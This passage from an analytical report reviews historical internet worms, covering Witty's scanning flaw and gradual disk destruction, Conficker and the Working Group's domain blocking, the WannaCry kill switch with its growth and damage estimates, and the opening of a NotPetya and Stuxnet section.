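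Witty's random number generator went through all 2³² possible numbers before repeating any, so using each number as an address would eventually have covered the whole internet. Witty instead made each address by joining the first halves of two consecutive numbers, probably because its author had followed standard advice that those digits are more random. This left out 431,554,560 addresses, or 10.05% of the total, and produced an equal number of other addresses twice.

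The missing addresses were spread evenly across the internet, so the error made Witty skip roughly a tenth of the vulnerable machines. Some of them were infected anyway. Kumar and colleagues counted 12,451 infected addresses, including 404 that Witty never tried. This could happen because a few ISS products could catch the worm from traffic meant for other machines, and some computers had more than one address. Correcting the error would therefore have increased infections by about 11% at most.

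### Did Witty target the US military?

Shannon and Moore saw 110 machines infected within Witty's first ten seconds, far too many for one copy to have found by random scanning. They inferred that the attacker had started with a list of vulnerable machines or with machines he already controlled. Kumar and colleagues traced a large group of the early victims to a single US military installation. They concluded that the attacker had used a list and speculated that he was an insider at ISS.

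Errata Security (2014) offered a different explanation. Some ISS products watched all the traffic on a network, so a packet sent to any address there could infect them. A product that watched 16 million addresses was 16 million times as likely to be infected as an ordinary computer. The US Army owned huge blocks of addresses and monitored many of them with these products.

Witty's packets contained leftover data from the sender's memory, and each new copy inherited some of it from its parent. If the attacker had launched the worm at a list of a hundred targets, there should have been about a hundred different versions of this data. Errata Security found two, which suggests that the attacker infected only two machines directly and that the worm then spread among Army monitors within fractions of a second.

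Kumar and colleagues rejected this possibility because many of the early victims began scanning before any worm packet had reached their local block of about 65,000 addresses. But Errata Security reports that the Army assigned addresses from this one installation to monitors at other bases. If so, the monitors were watching traffic elsewhere, and checking their local block would not show how they were infected. The inherited data is more direct evidence, and it makes an attack on the military less likely. The head start made little difference to defenders, since Weaver and Ellis estimated that Witty would have spread worldwide in under two hours without it.

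### Destroying hosts and spreading from them

A worm that destroys its host machine can no longer spread from it. In 2005, a member of a network operators' mailing list wrote that destructive worms rarely spread widely because they do not survive for long. Stephen (2005) replied that this assumes the worm has to find its victims as it spreads. An attacker who already has a list of victims does not need each infected machine to keep searching.

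In the growth equation, destroying machines adds to the removal rate, γ, just as cleaning them does. For the worm to keep growing, each copy must infect more than one other machine, on average, before its own machine fails. Early in the outbreaks, a copy of Code Red took about 33 minutes to find a new victim, a copy of Witty about six minutes and a copy of Slammer about 12 seconds. Destroying machines within a few minutes would therefore have stopped Code Red but hardly affected Slammer. Delaying the destruction also avoids most of its effect on the worm's spread. If Slammer had started erasing disks ten minutes after its release, it would already have infected nearly all of its victims.

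Witty's author avoided the conflict by making the damage gradual. Each time the worm tried to overwrite data, it picked one of eight possible disk numbers at random, so on a machine with one disk only one attempt in eight succeeded. It sent an average of 160,000 packets for every 64-kilobyte block it destroyed on such a machine. With 12,000 vulnerable machines on the internet, a copy needed about 358,000 packets to hit one, so a typical machine with one disk had lost only two or three blocks by the time it infected another.

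The damage still accumulated. Kumar and colleagues found that about half of the infected machines had connections of 100 megabits a second. At that speed, Witty would have overwritten about 17 megabytes an hour on a machine with one disk.

Half of the infected machines were inactive 12 hours after the worm's release. Filtering and cleaning contributed, but Shannon and Moore think the machines were inactive mainly because the worm had crashed them. *Fast-Moving Worm Crashes Computers* (2004) reports a similar decline in data from the SANS Institute, a security training organization. The number of machines scanning for victims fell from more than 6,000 to about 2,000 within 24 hours, and to about 1,000 by Monday morning.

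Witty destroyed the machines it needed to spread, but only after it had almost run out of new ones to infect. This shortened the period of heavy traffic but saved few disks. The gradual overwriting of disks may have helped some owners more, because restarting an infected machine early stopped the damage, at least until another copy of the worm reached it.

### How quickly defenders would have had to act

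In *Internet Quarantine*, Moore and colleagues simulated what it would take to contain a worm by blocking its traffic. They modelled 360,000 vulnerable machines, about as many as Code Red had infected, and at first had each infected machine make ten infection attempts a second. They measured infections after 24 hours at the 95th percentile of at least 100 runs, because a defense that could handle only an average outbreak would often fail. They included the time needed to detect the worm, warn everyone and turn on the block in the reaction time.

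Researchers simulated two ways to contain a worm. With address blocking, defenders reject all traffic from machines they know to be infected. Even if everybody on the internet took part, they had to block each machine within 20 minutes to keep infections to 1%. A copy of the simulated worm took about that long to find its next victim, so with any longer delay the worm could keep growing. With content filtering, defenders block packets that contain the worm's code. One detection then protects against every copy, so defenders had two hours to respond.

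Faster worms left much less time to respond. If a worm made 100 infection attempts a second, keeping infections to 10% required address blocking within three minutes or content filtering within 18 minutes. At 1,000 attempts a second, even content filtering had to start within two minutes.

Moore and colleagues then tested content filtering on a map of the real internet, with only some networks taking part. The table compares these results with those for filtering by everyone.

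| Tries per second | Who filters | Reaction time | Machines infected after 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Everyone | 2 hours | Under 1% |
| 10 | 75% of customer networks | 2 hours | Over 25% |
| 10 | 40 largest internet providers | 2 hours | Under 5% |
| 100 | Everyone | 18 minutes | 10% |
| 100 | 100 largest internet providers | Immediate | At least 18% |

The large providers did better because they carry other networks' traffic. The ten largest alone could block almost 90% of the routes between vulnerable machines. But even the 100 largest left about 1% of routes open, and a worm making 100 attempts a second could still infect a large share of the machines through them.

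These figures apply roughly to Slammer, because a worm's early growth depends on the number of vulnerable machines multiplied by the scanning rate. Slammer's 75,000 machines at 4,000 tries a second are equivalent to 360,000 machines at about 830 tries a second. Filters across the whole internet would therefore have needed to start within two or three minutes. Witty was slower, but within 17 minutes of its release it had infected about a third of the victims it would reach in the first 75 minutes. It also varied its packet sizes and destination ports, which made simple filters less effective.

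Moore and colleagues concluded that containment would have to be automatic and that internet providers would have to cooperate closely. But a mistaken automatic filtering rule could block legitimate traffic across much of the internet before anyone had time to check it.

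## Conficker: a coordinated response and an attack that never came

Conficker appeared in November 2008 and infected millions of Windows computers within a few months. Its operators wanted a botnet, a network of infected machines that they could control remotely. A botnet is useful only if it lasts, so defenders had time to organize, unlike with Slammer and Witty, which had done most of their damage within hours. Their joint response was probably the largest to any worm up to then, and the attack they feared never came. The response may have prevented it, or the operators may have decided against it.

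Microsoft released a patch on October 23, about four weeks before the worm appeared. The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a study for the US Department of Homeland Security, drew on interviews with 15 of the defenders. It cites an estimate that 30% of Windows computers still lacked the patch in January 2009. By that estimate, patching had protected about 70% of Windows computers from the worm's main exploit.

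Nobody has a reliable count of the infected machines. Halstead and Righetti put the number at about 10 million. In *An Analysis of Conficker's Logic and Rendezvous Points*, Porras, Saidi and Yegneswaran (2009) estimated in March that fewer than four million machines were actively infected, and they thought the press figures were too high. A security company put the peak at 15 million. As with Code Red, changing internet addresses make counting difficult. Researchers recorded 223 million infected addresses in 2009 alone.

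### How infected machines received instructions

The operators of earlier botnets usually had infected machines contact a few dozen fixed domain names, which defenders could block. Conficker instead calculated a new list of names every day. Each copy got the date from a large website, such as Google or Yahoo, and used it to seed a random-number formula, so every copy produced the same 250 names. A shared seed had crippled the first version of Code Red, but it let Conficker's operators know in advance which names their machines would try.

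The first version, Conficker A, used five domain endings, including .com and .org, and went through its list every three hours. Conficker B, released on December 29, used eight endings and a separate list of 250 names. The operators had to register only one of that day's names to send new code to all the machines running one version, while defenders had to block every name on both lists.

Anyone who worked out the formula could also register a name, so the authors used a digital signature to keep control, as Porras and colleagues describe. For each new program, they calculated a 512-bit fingerprint, M, and encrypted the program with M as the password. They then used a secret number, d, to calculate a signature:

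Sig = M^d mod n

Here "mod n" means the remainder after division by n. The infected machine downloaded the encrypted program and the signature. Every copy of the worm contained n and a public number, e, which it used to recover the password:

M = Sig^e mod n

The worm decrypted the program, calculated its fingerprint again and ran the program only if the result matched M. Researchers who registered a domain name could count the machines that contacted it, but without the private key d, neither they nor a rival criminal could send those machines a program that the worm would accept.

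### How defenders blocked the names

In late 2008, the security company FireEye tried to stop another botnet, Srizbi, by registering its domain names before the operators could. After about two weeks FireEye could no longer afford the registrations, and the operators regained control. Conficker's opponents avoided this cost by bringing in the organizations that manage domain names. ICANN, which coordinates the internet's naming system, waived its registration fees, and most of the companies that register names did not charge either.

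Microsoft announced the Conficker Working Group on February 12, 2009, and offered a $250,000 reward for information leading to the arrest of the worm's authors. By then, the group had registered every domain name on the worm's lists for the next ten days. It pointed the names at its own servers, known as sinkholes, which recorded the machines that tried to connect. Chinese authorities agreed to block the names ending in .cn.

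The worm's creators responded within days. On February 16, researchers found a version that could receive new code without contacting a listed domain name. Conficker C followed by early March. It was programmed to generate 50,000 domain names a day from April 1, spread over more than 100 endings, most of which belonged to individual countries. It also added direct links between infected machines, which let them pass each other new code and run it (Porras, Saidi and Yegneswaran, 2009, *Conficker C P2P Protocol and Implementation*).

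The longer list greatly increased the defenders' work, but it also limited the harm from missing a single name. Each copy of Conficker C tried only 500 of the 50,000 names in a day. If every copy chose its 500 independently, an attacker using a name that the defenders missed could reach about 1% of the machines that day, or 10,000 out of a million. A missed name on an older list could give the attacker access to every online machine running the version that used that list. The direct links removed this advantage, because a few updated machines could pass the new code to the rest. Some members of the Working Group thought the long list was a diversion and the direct links were the real threat.

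The group had less than three weeks to get help from more than 100 countries. Most agreed, though a few said that registering the domain names would break their laws. Some names already had legitimate owners. Southwest Airlines, for example, owned one that infected machines were due to contact on March 13, and redirected the traffic to a sinkhole to protect its website. On April 1 the defenders blocked all of Conficker C's names, and no attack came.

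In March, however, the group had mistakenly left two or three domain names unregistered (the Rendon Group gives both figures), and the operators used them to upgrade more machines to Conficker C. In total, nearly a million machines moved to the new version. Volunteers with other jobs were checking the lists, and interviewees thought a determined author could always have found another error.

### The machines that operators could still reach

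Nearly everyone the Rendon Group interviewed thought the Working Group had prevented the author from controlling the botnet. That is a fair description of Conficker A and B, but not of Conficker C. About a week after April 1, the operators used the direct links to install a spam program and fake antivirus software on machines running Conficker C. The version that did this, Conficker E, removed itself on May 3, but ICANN's *Conficker Summary and Review* notes that it left the direct links in place.

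The operators could therefore still reach about a million machines, out of perhaps four to six million. By December 2009, Conficker C was active at only 300,000 to 400,000 addresses, compared with about six million for the older versions. If the operators had no other way to reach the older versions, blocking cut the number of machines they could command by a factor of about five in April and nearly 20 by December. That is a large loss of control, but how much damage it prevented depends on what the operators would have done with the machines they could not reach.

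### Why blocking did not stop new infections

Blocking the domain names did not stop the worm from spreading, because infected machines did not need instructions to find new victims. Conficker A downloaded a public file that matched internet addresses to countries, and used it in choosing and attacking its targets. The file's owner moved it, which may have slowed the worm briefly, but the worm's authors built a copy into Conficker B.

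Blocking may still have prevented some infections by stopping the worm's creators from giving older copies new ways to spread. Conficker B had already added two such ways, through USB drives and through shared folders with weak passwords. But in May 2009 the security company Symantec estimated that the worm was still infecting 50,000 machines a day, including some that owners had already cleaned.

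Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten (2015), in *Post-Mortem of a Zombie*, used the sinkhole records to track infections in 62 countries from 2009 to 2014. They counted IP addresses by the hour, because a machine is less likely to change its address within an hour than within a week, and divided the count by each country's number of broadband subscribers. In most countries infections peaked around the end of 2010, two years after the patch. Asghari and colleagues think the worm had run out of vulnerable machines by then.

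### Why cleaning took years

After the peak, infections in each country fell by a roughly constant percentage a week. Asghari and colleagues described the decline with the equation

infections = H·e^(−γ(t − t_P))

where H is the number at the peak, t_P is the week of the peak and γ is the weekly rate of decline. The median γ was 0.009, which means that infections fell by 37% a year and took about 77 weeks to halve. The slowest countries managed about 23% a year and the fastest more than 50%. These rates understate how many machines people cleaned, because the worm was still infecting others.

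Several countries, including Germany, Japan and Australia, had national centers that told internet providers which customers had infected machines and helped those customers clean them. Asghari and colleagues found no sign that infections grew more slowly, peaked lower or fell faster in these countries. A test of the rates of decline gave a p-value of 0.54, so a difference at least as large as the one observed would often occur by chance. But the comparison included so few countries with centers that it could have missed a modest benefit. In addition, Germany's center opened only in 2010, after much of the country's response to Conficker had taken place.

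Software piracy and a country's general level of computing development explained 78% of the variation in peak infections between countries, after adjusting for how many people used vulnerable versions of Windows. Countries with high piracy had peaks 5.5 times as high as those with low piracy and similar development. This is a correlation, but a plausible mechanism is that people with unlicensed copies often turn off updates for fear that one will disable their software. In many countries, Conficker disappeared more slowly than the old versions of Windows it infected, so people replacing their computers may account for much of the decline.

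Asghari and colleagues suggest that once the Working Group had cut off the operators' control of infected machines, internet providers saw little reason to spend money cleaning them. But those machines were still open to other attacks. About 15% of the addresses infected with GameoverZeus, a more recent botnet, also had Conficker, or 6% when the researchers compared addresses day by day. Nearly a million machines still had Conficker after six years. Members of the Working Group considered cleanup the group's biggest failure, though some doubted that complete cleanup had ever been realistic.

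### What the operators wanted

The operators' choices suggest they wanted money. Conficker A tried to download a file from TrafficConverter.biz, a business that paid hackers to distribute scareware, which frightens people into buying useless security software. KrebsOnSecurity reported that at least 179,000 addresses contacted the site in 12 hours, but the file was not there. The attempted download may have been a failed effort to make money or, as KrebsOnSecurity suggested, a competitor's attempt to get the business shut down.

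The fake antivirus program that Conficker E installed in April 2009 cost victims between $50 and $100. The Rendon Group thought the operators had probably rented the botnet to another criminal group, because the program came from elsewhere and was set to remove itself after a month. In 2011 the journalist Mark Bowden, author of a book about Conficker, told public radio that the people behind it apparently wanted to make money (WYSO, 2011).

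Nobody knows how much they made from Conficker. In June 2011, police in several countries raided a scareware ring that had taken $72 million from about 960,000 victims. CRN's *FBI Busts International Scareware Rings* reported that this took place over three years. Ukraine's security service said people it interviewed had indicated that they used Conficker to spread fake antivirus software, IT World Canada reported. The FBI told KrebsOnSecurity only that there were signs that a version of Conficker was one of the delivery methods. The full $72 million therefore can't be counted as Conficker's damage.

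Operators seeking profit were unlikely to wipe millions of disks. But the profit motive does not explain why they stopped using the botnet after a month, when they could have kept selling scareware, sending spam or renting out machines for attacks on websites.

### Whether fear of prosecution held them back

*Report Details Why the Conficker Botnet Was Abandoned* (Bekker, 2019) summarizes Bowden's later explanation, which relied on a 2015 article in a US government journal with a small, security-cleared readership. Bowden wrote that most experts now blamed Ukrainian criminals, although some disagreed, and that the worm's growth had attracted so much attention that it became "too hot to use". Halstead and Righetti also say that the operators feared criminal repercussions, but they cite Bowden, so their account is not independent support. The published accounts infer this fear from the operators'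 behavior and do not quote them.

There is some evidence that the authors were thinking about the law from the start. Conficker A shut itself down on computers with a Ukrainian keyboard setting and avoided attacking Ukrainian addresses, so some analysts concluded that its author had ties to Ukraine and wanted to avoid breaking local law. But Conficker B dropped the keyboard check, and the authors released several new versions in the two months after Microsoft offered its reward. Even if they were afraid, they were at first still willing to improve the botnet and make some money from it.

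Arrests cannot have caused the silence that followed, because they came two years later. Wikipedia's article *Conficker worm* says that police arrested four men, one of whom pleaded guilty and was sentenced to four years in prison. The operators may have expected to be arrested, especially since the scareware led police to search harder for them. They may also have quarrelled, lost the private key they needed to sign new code, or found an easier way to make money.

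### How to tell whether they were blocked

If blocking stopped the operators, they should have kept trying to register domain names and made heavy use of any machines they could still reach. They were still trying in March 2009, when they used names the defenders had missed, so blocking did hold them back then. Their behavior after April fits this explanation much less well. They could still reach the machines running Conficker C, and some countries later said they would stop blocking its names, yet the Rendon Group knew of no further updates or instructions when it wrote its report in June 2010.

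A million machines would have been enough for a serious attack. Code Red's author had tried to flood the White House website with about a third as many. The operators did not launch a destructive attack with the machines they controlled, which suggests that they would not have launched one with the rest. If they would otherwise have used the whole botnet as they used Conficker C, blocking reduced the scareware's damage by a factor of about five. The factor would be much larger only if they or a customer had wanted to do something that required several million machines.

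Better evidence could come from the operators' messages, their negotiations with customers or their testimony. If they turned down a customer who wanted to rent the botnet for a large attack, that would suggest restraint, and the reason they gave could show whether they feared the police or weren't interested. Records of repeated, failed attempts to register domain names after April would support the Working Group's account. The US court records were sealed at the time of the 2011 raids.

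### Deterrence as a defense

The threat of prosecution is a defense that works by changing attackers' aims, since it can make them choose a milder payload or leave a botnet unused. Halstead and Righetti argue that criminals face a trade-off, because a worm that reaches more victims may make more money for them but also puts more pressure on governments to catch the people behind it. They point out that Russia, which rarely prosecutes cybercriminals, arrested members of the DarkSide group after its attack on the US company Colonial Pipeline caused a diplomatic incident. That attack did not involve a worm.

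The Working Group may have added to this deterrent. Its work attracted publicity, and one member thought it might have discouraged the author by making the botnet harder to use. If so, the coordinated response could deserve credit for the operators' restraint as well as for blocking domain names, though the two effects cannot simply be added together.

Deterrence also left millions of machines infected, so it worked only as long as everyone who could control them was cautious. The signature check that the worm's creators had built in helped, because it kept less cautious criminals from easily taking over the botnet. Some researchers interviewed by the Rendon Group still worried that a government or a very skilled hacker could take it over with considerable effort.

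## WannaCry: the kill switch and how much of its discovery was luck

WannaCry began spreading on May 12, 2017, and encrypted files on a few hundred thousand Windows computers. That afternoon a British researcher, Marcus Hutchins, registered a domain name he had found in the worm. The worm then encrypted very few new machines, which he had not expected. WannaCry is therefore the usual example of an outbreak cut short by luck, although registering such names was part of his job.

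The worm's exploit, EternalBlue, came from the US National Security Agency (NSA). It attacked a flaw in SMB, which Windows computers use to share files over a network. Microsoft released a patch on March 14, and Quartz's *Inside the digital heist that terrorized the world* notes that the company, unusually, credited nobody with finding the flaw. Exactly a month later, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue with other hacking tools. *WannaCry and Vulnerabilities* (Schneier, 2017) describes the group as hackers with links to Russia who had stolen the tools from the NSA. WannaCry appeared four weeks after the leak, and NotPetya's makers used the same exploit soon afterwards.

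### The domain check

On each new machine, WannaCry first tried to connect to a gibberish web address and quit if the connection succeeded. Nobody owned the address at first, so the connection always failed, and the worm installed itself, started encrypting files and demanded $300 in bitcoin. Lee, Mercer and colleagues at the security group Cisco Talos found that it also looked for more victims on the local network and at random internet addresses.

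Registering the domain did not stop copies already running. According to Kryptos Logic's *WannaCry* (2017), an account by Hutchins's employer, a copy scanned for up to 24 hours and checked the domain again only when its machine restarted. These copies went on breaking into other computers, but there the worm reached the domain and quit before encrypting anything or spreading further.

Some encryption continued because some machines could not reach the domain. The code printed in Kryptos Logic's December 2017 review, *WannaCry*, tries to connect directly, so the check failed on networks where computers reach the web only through an intermediary, called a proxy. Halstead and Righetti add that firewalls blocked the connection in some places and that some internet providers may have blacklisted the domain, unwittingly exposing their customers. People also flooded the domain's servers with traffic.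 If the servers had gone down during the first two days, the worm could have started spreading again.

### Why the check was there

WannaCry's authors have never explained why it checked the domain. They may have wanted a way to stop the worm if it got out of hand. Hutchins thought the check was a botched attempt to avoid analysis. Researchers often run malware in a sandbox, an isolated test system, and some sandboxes answer every web request, even for domains that don't exist. A reply from an unregistered domain would therefore be a sign that the worm was in a sandbox. Another malicious program, Necurs, tried five random domains for this purpose, but WannaCry always used the same one, so registering it made every infected machine look like a sandbox.

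Grooten (2017), in *The WannaCry kill switch wasn't inserted to make someone a hero*, doubted that WannaCry's check for an unregistered domain was meant as a kill switch or as a way to detect a sandbox. Researchers were widely known to register such domains quickly, and there were better ways to do either.

In 2025, Hutchins told the podcast Darknet Diaries that many signs in the code suggested an unfinished worm that had escaped early. One sign was that WannaCry used only three bitcoin addresses for all its victims, so its operators could not tell who had paid. Ransomware normally creates a separate address for each victim. An early escape would explain both the crude kill-switch check and the flawed payment system, but the evidence for it is indirect.

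The reason for the kill switch affects whether the attackers' aims or their errors get credit for limiting the damage. A deliberate kill switch would mean the attackers wanted some control over the damage, while a failed sandbox test or an accidental release would be a mistake.

### How lucky the discovery was

Hutchins was supposed to be on holiday that week. He described the day under his pseudonym, MalwareTech, in *How to Accidentally Stop a Global Cyber Attacks* (2017). At about 2:30 p.m. UK time, he came back from lunch to reports that computers were down at hospitals across the country. He got a copy of the worm from another researcher, ran it, saw it contact an unregistered domain and registered the name. The registration is usually put at about seven hours into the attack.

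He had registered several thousand such domains in the previous year. As with Conficker's domains, owning them let researchers count infected machines and sometimes disrupt an attack. Kryptos Logic already had servers to receive the traffic.

For several hours, Hutchins did not know that registering the domain had stopped the worm. An analyst at Talos asked him for his copy of the worm and could not get it to run. At about 6:30 p.m. an employee told him, wrongly, that the registration had caused the worm to encrypt everyone's files. Hutchins then saw a post by Darien Huss of the security company Proofpoint, who had found that the worm no longer worked now that somebody controlled the domain. To check, Hutchins blocked his test machine from reaching the domain and ran the worm again, and this time it encrypted his files.

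Grooten argued that "someone was always bound to register the domain" because the practice was so common. That is probably right, but a short delay would have mattered. Huss published his finding about three hours after the registration. If nobody had registered the domain until then, and infections had kept doubling every 1.2 hours, the rate Halstead and Righetti estimate, they would have risen almost sixfold, from 230,000 to about 1.3 million.

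Two days later, the researcher Matt Suiche found the domain in a new variant in less than a minute, by his own account (msuiche, *WannaCry*, 2017). By then everybody knew what to look for, so his speed is little evidence of how long the first registration would have taken without Hutchins.

The greater luck was that registering the domain stopped the worm at all. Hutchins told Darknet Diaries that stopping ransomware while it is spreading is almost impossible, and he had expected at best to find a weakness he could exploit. The worm was therefore stopped early mainly because of the attackers' design, which a routine defensive practice was likely to expose. Hutchins's own luck was mostly in the timing, and may have stopped the worm only a few hours sooner.

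### Which machines WannaCry could infect

The patch had been available for 59 days when the worm appeared. A year after the outbreak, the security company Avast found that 29% of Windows PCs still had the flaw, according to Information Security Buzz. The share was presumably at least as high during the outbreak, so patching had probably reduced the number of vulnerable machines by no more than about 71%.

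Patching may still have been essential to the kill switch's success. If there had been three and a half times as many targets, the simple growth equation implies that infections would have doubled about every 20 minutes instead of every 1.2 hours. The worm could then have reached most of its targets before Hutchins registered the domain.

Newer versions of Windows also resisted the worm, because its exploit worked only against Windows 8 and earlier. Microsoft knew of no infected computer running Windows 10. Halstead and Righetti cite estimates of 1.5 billion Windows users and 400 million computers with the older versions. Together, these figures would put nearly three quarters of Windows machines out of the worm's reach, although they come from different sources. The effect of Windows 10's security features is hard to separate from that of patching, because Microsoft installs updates automatically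 on most computers.

WannaCry also failed on Windows XP, an old system with the same flaw. When Kryptos Logic attacked two versions of XP in its laboratory, one crashed and neither became infected. Windows 7 became infected after several attempts. These results agree with *WannaCry Aftershock*, Mackenzie's 2019 study for the security company Sophos, which reports that more than 97% of detections during the outbreak were on Windows 7.

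Bitsight's *A Growing Risk Ignored* found that nearly 20% of the Windows computers it examined in March 2017 ran XP or its successor, Vista. XP had no patch until Microsoft released an emergency one during the outbreak, so XP's share of the vulnerable machines was probably larger than its share of all computers. The worm's failure on XP may therefore have spared many machines, though some of them crashed.

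### Growth without the kill switch

Halstead and Righetti ask what would have happened if WannaCry had had no kill switch and nobody had installed the patch. They start with 230,000 infections and assume that the number keeps doubling every 1.2 hours, so that after t more hours it is

infections = 230,000 × 2^(t/1.2)

They calculate 737,000 infections after two hours and 248 million after 12. (Using the rounded doubling time in the formula gives slightly lower figures.) An hour later the total would pass 400 million, their estimate of the number of computers running a vulnerable version of Windows.

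The doubling time is uncertain. If infections doubled about every 70 minutes, growing from one machine to 230,000 would take almost 18 doublings, or about 21 hours. To reach that number in seven hours, the worm would have had to start on about 4,000 machines or double every 24 minutes. It may instead have started earlier. Bizcommunity's *Evolution of the ransomware* reports that the security company Kaspersky found network logs suggesting that the spread began on May 11. If infections did double every 24 minutes, two more hours would have brought the total to more than seven million.

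Halstead and Righetti cite *Modeling Self-Propagating Malware with Epidemiological Models* (Chernikova, Gozzi and colleagues, 2022) as evidence that WannaCry grew exponentially. That study used records of the worm spreading among 51 virtual machines on an isolated network, with 15 combinations of scanning speed and number of scanning threads. In each run the worm infected between 5 and 10 machines, then stopped finding new ones. Chernikova and colleagues suggest that some of the remaining machines may have been immune. An experiment this small cannot show how fast WannaCry grew across the internet. Halstead and Righetti argue more convincingly that the real outbreak spread too fast for its growth to have been anything but exponential.

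The starting figure, the widely reported total of 200,000 infections, is also uncertain. Kryptos Logic thought this total came from its own count of machines contacting the domain, many of which the kill switch would have protected. However, its separate estimate of the machines that WannaCry encrypted was similar, at a few hundred thousand.

The projection also combines two different situations. Its doubling time comes from an outbreak in which many machines had the patch, but its limit of 400 million assumes that none did. The worm would have spread faster if no machines had been patched, and would have had fewer machines to infect if many had.

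Most of the 400 million also could not be reached directly from the internet. Rapid7's *National Exposure Index 2017* (2017) confirmed only about 800,000 Windows machines that accepted SMB connections from the internet. The founder of Shodan, a search engine for connected devices, counted over two million, according to SecurityWeek. The worm could reach other computers only from an infected machine on the same network. To infect 400 million computers through two million exposed machines, it would have had to spread from each one to about 200 others on average. Some large organizations have networks of that size, but most homes and small businesses do not.

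The table shows how much these assumptions matter. The last three rows use the S-shaped growth equation with the same starting number and early doubling time.

| Assumption | Infections after 2 more hours | After 12 more hours |
|---|---|---|
| Constant doubling | 737,000 | 248 million |
| S-curve, 400 million vulnerable | 736,000 | 153 million |
| S-curve, 29% of those unpatched | 734,000 | 79 million |
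| S-curve, 2 million exposed machines only | 588,000 | 2 million |

The last row is too low as a forecast because it leaves out spread inside networks. But the two-hour figures are close together, while the 12-hour figures differ by a factor of more than 100. The projection therefore supports the claim that a short delay would have been harmful much better than the claim that WannaCry would have infected hundreds of millions of machines.

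None of these figures accounts for how people responded to the attack. Dark Reading's *Speed of Windows 10 Adoption Not Affected by WannaCry* reports a survey in which 86% of businesses took preventive measures after hearing about it. Some would have acted too late, since the 12 hours after the registration were a Friday evening and night in Europe. But many office computers would have been switched off for the weekend, so the worm could not have reached them until Monday.

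### Counting the infections it prevented

Kryptos Logic could measure the kill switch's effect more directly, because every machine that reached the domain left a record. After two weeks, it estimated that the kill switch had prevented 14 to 16 million infections and reinfections. After removing floods of fake traffic and other irrelevant visits, it counted connections from about 727,000 internet addresses. Many addresses sent hundreds or thousands of requests a day, which suggested that whole networks of infected machines shared a single address.

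Most of the 14 to 16 million were probably repeats, because a machine remained vulnerable after the kill switch stopped an infection, and the worm could break in again the next hour. Kryptos Logic estimated that the kill switch had protected two to three million different machines, about ten times the 230,000 in Halstead and Righetti's projection. Halstead and Righetti suggest that infections could have been 50 to 200 times higher without the kill switch. The lower end is close to what one gets by counting all of the 14 to 16 million as separate machines, and the upper end relies on Kryptos Logic's guess that the worm could have infected tens of millions.

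The figure of two to three million may understate what would have happened without the kill switch, since the protected machines could not infect others. It may also overstate it, because it covers two weeks in which many owners saw no damage that would have alerted them. In one organization, a single infection on May 18 had grown to nearly 150,000 connections by May 25. If the worm had been encrypting files there, somebody would probably have started disconnecting machines much sooner.

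Later totals are even harder to interpret. By December 2017, Kryptos Logic had counted about 900 million prevented attacks, more than twice the number of computers WannaCry could have infected.

### The variants without a working kill switch

Anyone with a copy of WannaCry could remove the check by changing a few bytes. Two altered versions appeared on May 14, and Kaspersky did not think the original authors had made either. One looked for a different domain, which Suiche registered. He reported that this stopped about 10,000 machines from spreading it. Check Point's *New Kill-Switch, New Sinkhole* describes the same fix for another variant, which contacted its domain about once a second.

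The other May 14 version had no working kill switch and could still spread, but the archive containing its encryption program was corrupt, so it encrypted nothing. Kaspersky had not seen it infect any of its customers at that point.

Versions of WannaCry that bypassed the kill switch and had a corrupt archive later became the most common. Mackenzie examined 5.1 million attacks that Sophos blocked in the last three months of 2018. They involved 12,481 versions of the worm's file, and the original accounted for only 40 attacks. He obtained 2,725 of the versions, which together made up nearly 98% of the attacks. All of them bypassed the kill switch and had a corrupt archive. The version from May 14, 2017, alone accounted for 29% of the attacks.

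These variants show that WannaCry could keep spreading for years once somebody had removed the check, but not how fast it would have spread on the first afternoon. Organizations had begun to patch and block the worm by May 14. Mackenzie's figures also don't measure how many machines were infected, because they count attempts against protected computers.

The variants that survived are also a biased sample. Victims notice a worm that encrypts their files, while one that does nothing visible can stay on a neglected network for years. The survivors therefore don't show that removing the kill switch was harmless. Code Red's corrected version had done far more harm than the original, whereas the most successful altered version of WannaCry was almost harmless because its archive was damaged.

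### What WannaCry cost

Halstead and Righetti estimate that WannaCry did $1 billion to $4 billion of damage. To get the upper figure, they divide their estimate of NotPetya's damage by the number of machines NotPetya infected, then multiply the result, about $17,000 per machine, by the 230,000 machines WannaCry infected. They treat this as an upper bound because WannaCry did less damage per machine and its victims could sometimes recover their files without paying.

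The lower figure starts from Ghafur and colleagues' estimate that the attack cost English hospitals and specialist clinics about £6 million. Halstead and Righetti scaled this up to all of England's National Health Service and then to the world. They have little confidence in the result, and the starting figure is disputed. The UK health department put the cost to the health service at £92 million, which would imply $68 billion worldwide under Halstead and Righetti's simplest scaling. That is probably far too high, because the health service was one of the best-known victims and its losses were unlikely to be typical.

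For their growth projection, Halstead and Righetti put the actual damage at $2 billion, or almost $9,000 per infection. On that basis, two more hours of spread would have raised the total to $6 billion, and 12 more hours to $2.2 trillion. They reject the $2.2 trillion estimate, which is far above their worst case of about $100 billion, because defenders would have responded and damage probably rises more slowly than infections.

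Kryptos Logic guessed that the damage could have reached tens of billions of dollars without the kill switch. At $9,000 per machine, the two to three million machines it counted would have added about $18 billion to $27 billion in damage. The actual increase would probably have been smaller, because many of those machines were on the same networks.

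## NotPetya and Stuxnet: state worms built for particular targets

Sandworm, a hacking group in the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, released NotPetya against Ukraine in June 2017. Stuxnet, which an antivirus company discovered in 2010, sabotaged centrifuges that Iran used to enrich uranium. Halstead and Righetti attribute Stuxnet to the United States and its allies. Skilled authors built each worm for a particular target, but both worms spread far beyond their targets. Stuxnet did little harm elsewhere, whereas most of NotPetya's measured cost fell outside Ukraine.

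### How NotPetya got in and spread

Sandworm distributed NotPetya through M.E.Doc, accounting software that companies across Ukraine used to report their taxes. The software's maker had left at least one server without updates for more than four years. *The Subversive Trilemma* (Maschmeyer, 2021), a study of five Russian cyber operations against Ukraine, describes how the group took over the firm's update server and hid malicious code in updates that customers' computers installed automatically. In May 2017 the group distributed another program, XData, the same way. XData hit only 134 victims and may have been a trial run. The group sent out NotPetya on June 22 and activated it five days later.

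NotPetya spread from the first infected machine through the rest of the local network using EternalBlue, the leaked NSA exploit that WannaCry had used six weeks earlier, and Mimikatz, a tool that reads passwords from a computer's memory. Mimikatz let the worm reach machines that did not have the flaw EternalBlue exploits (Columbia SIPA, 2022).

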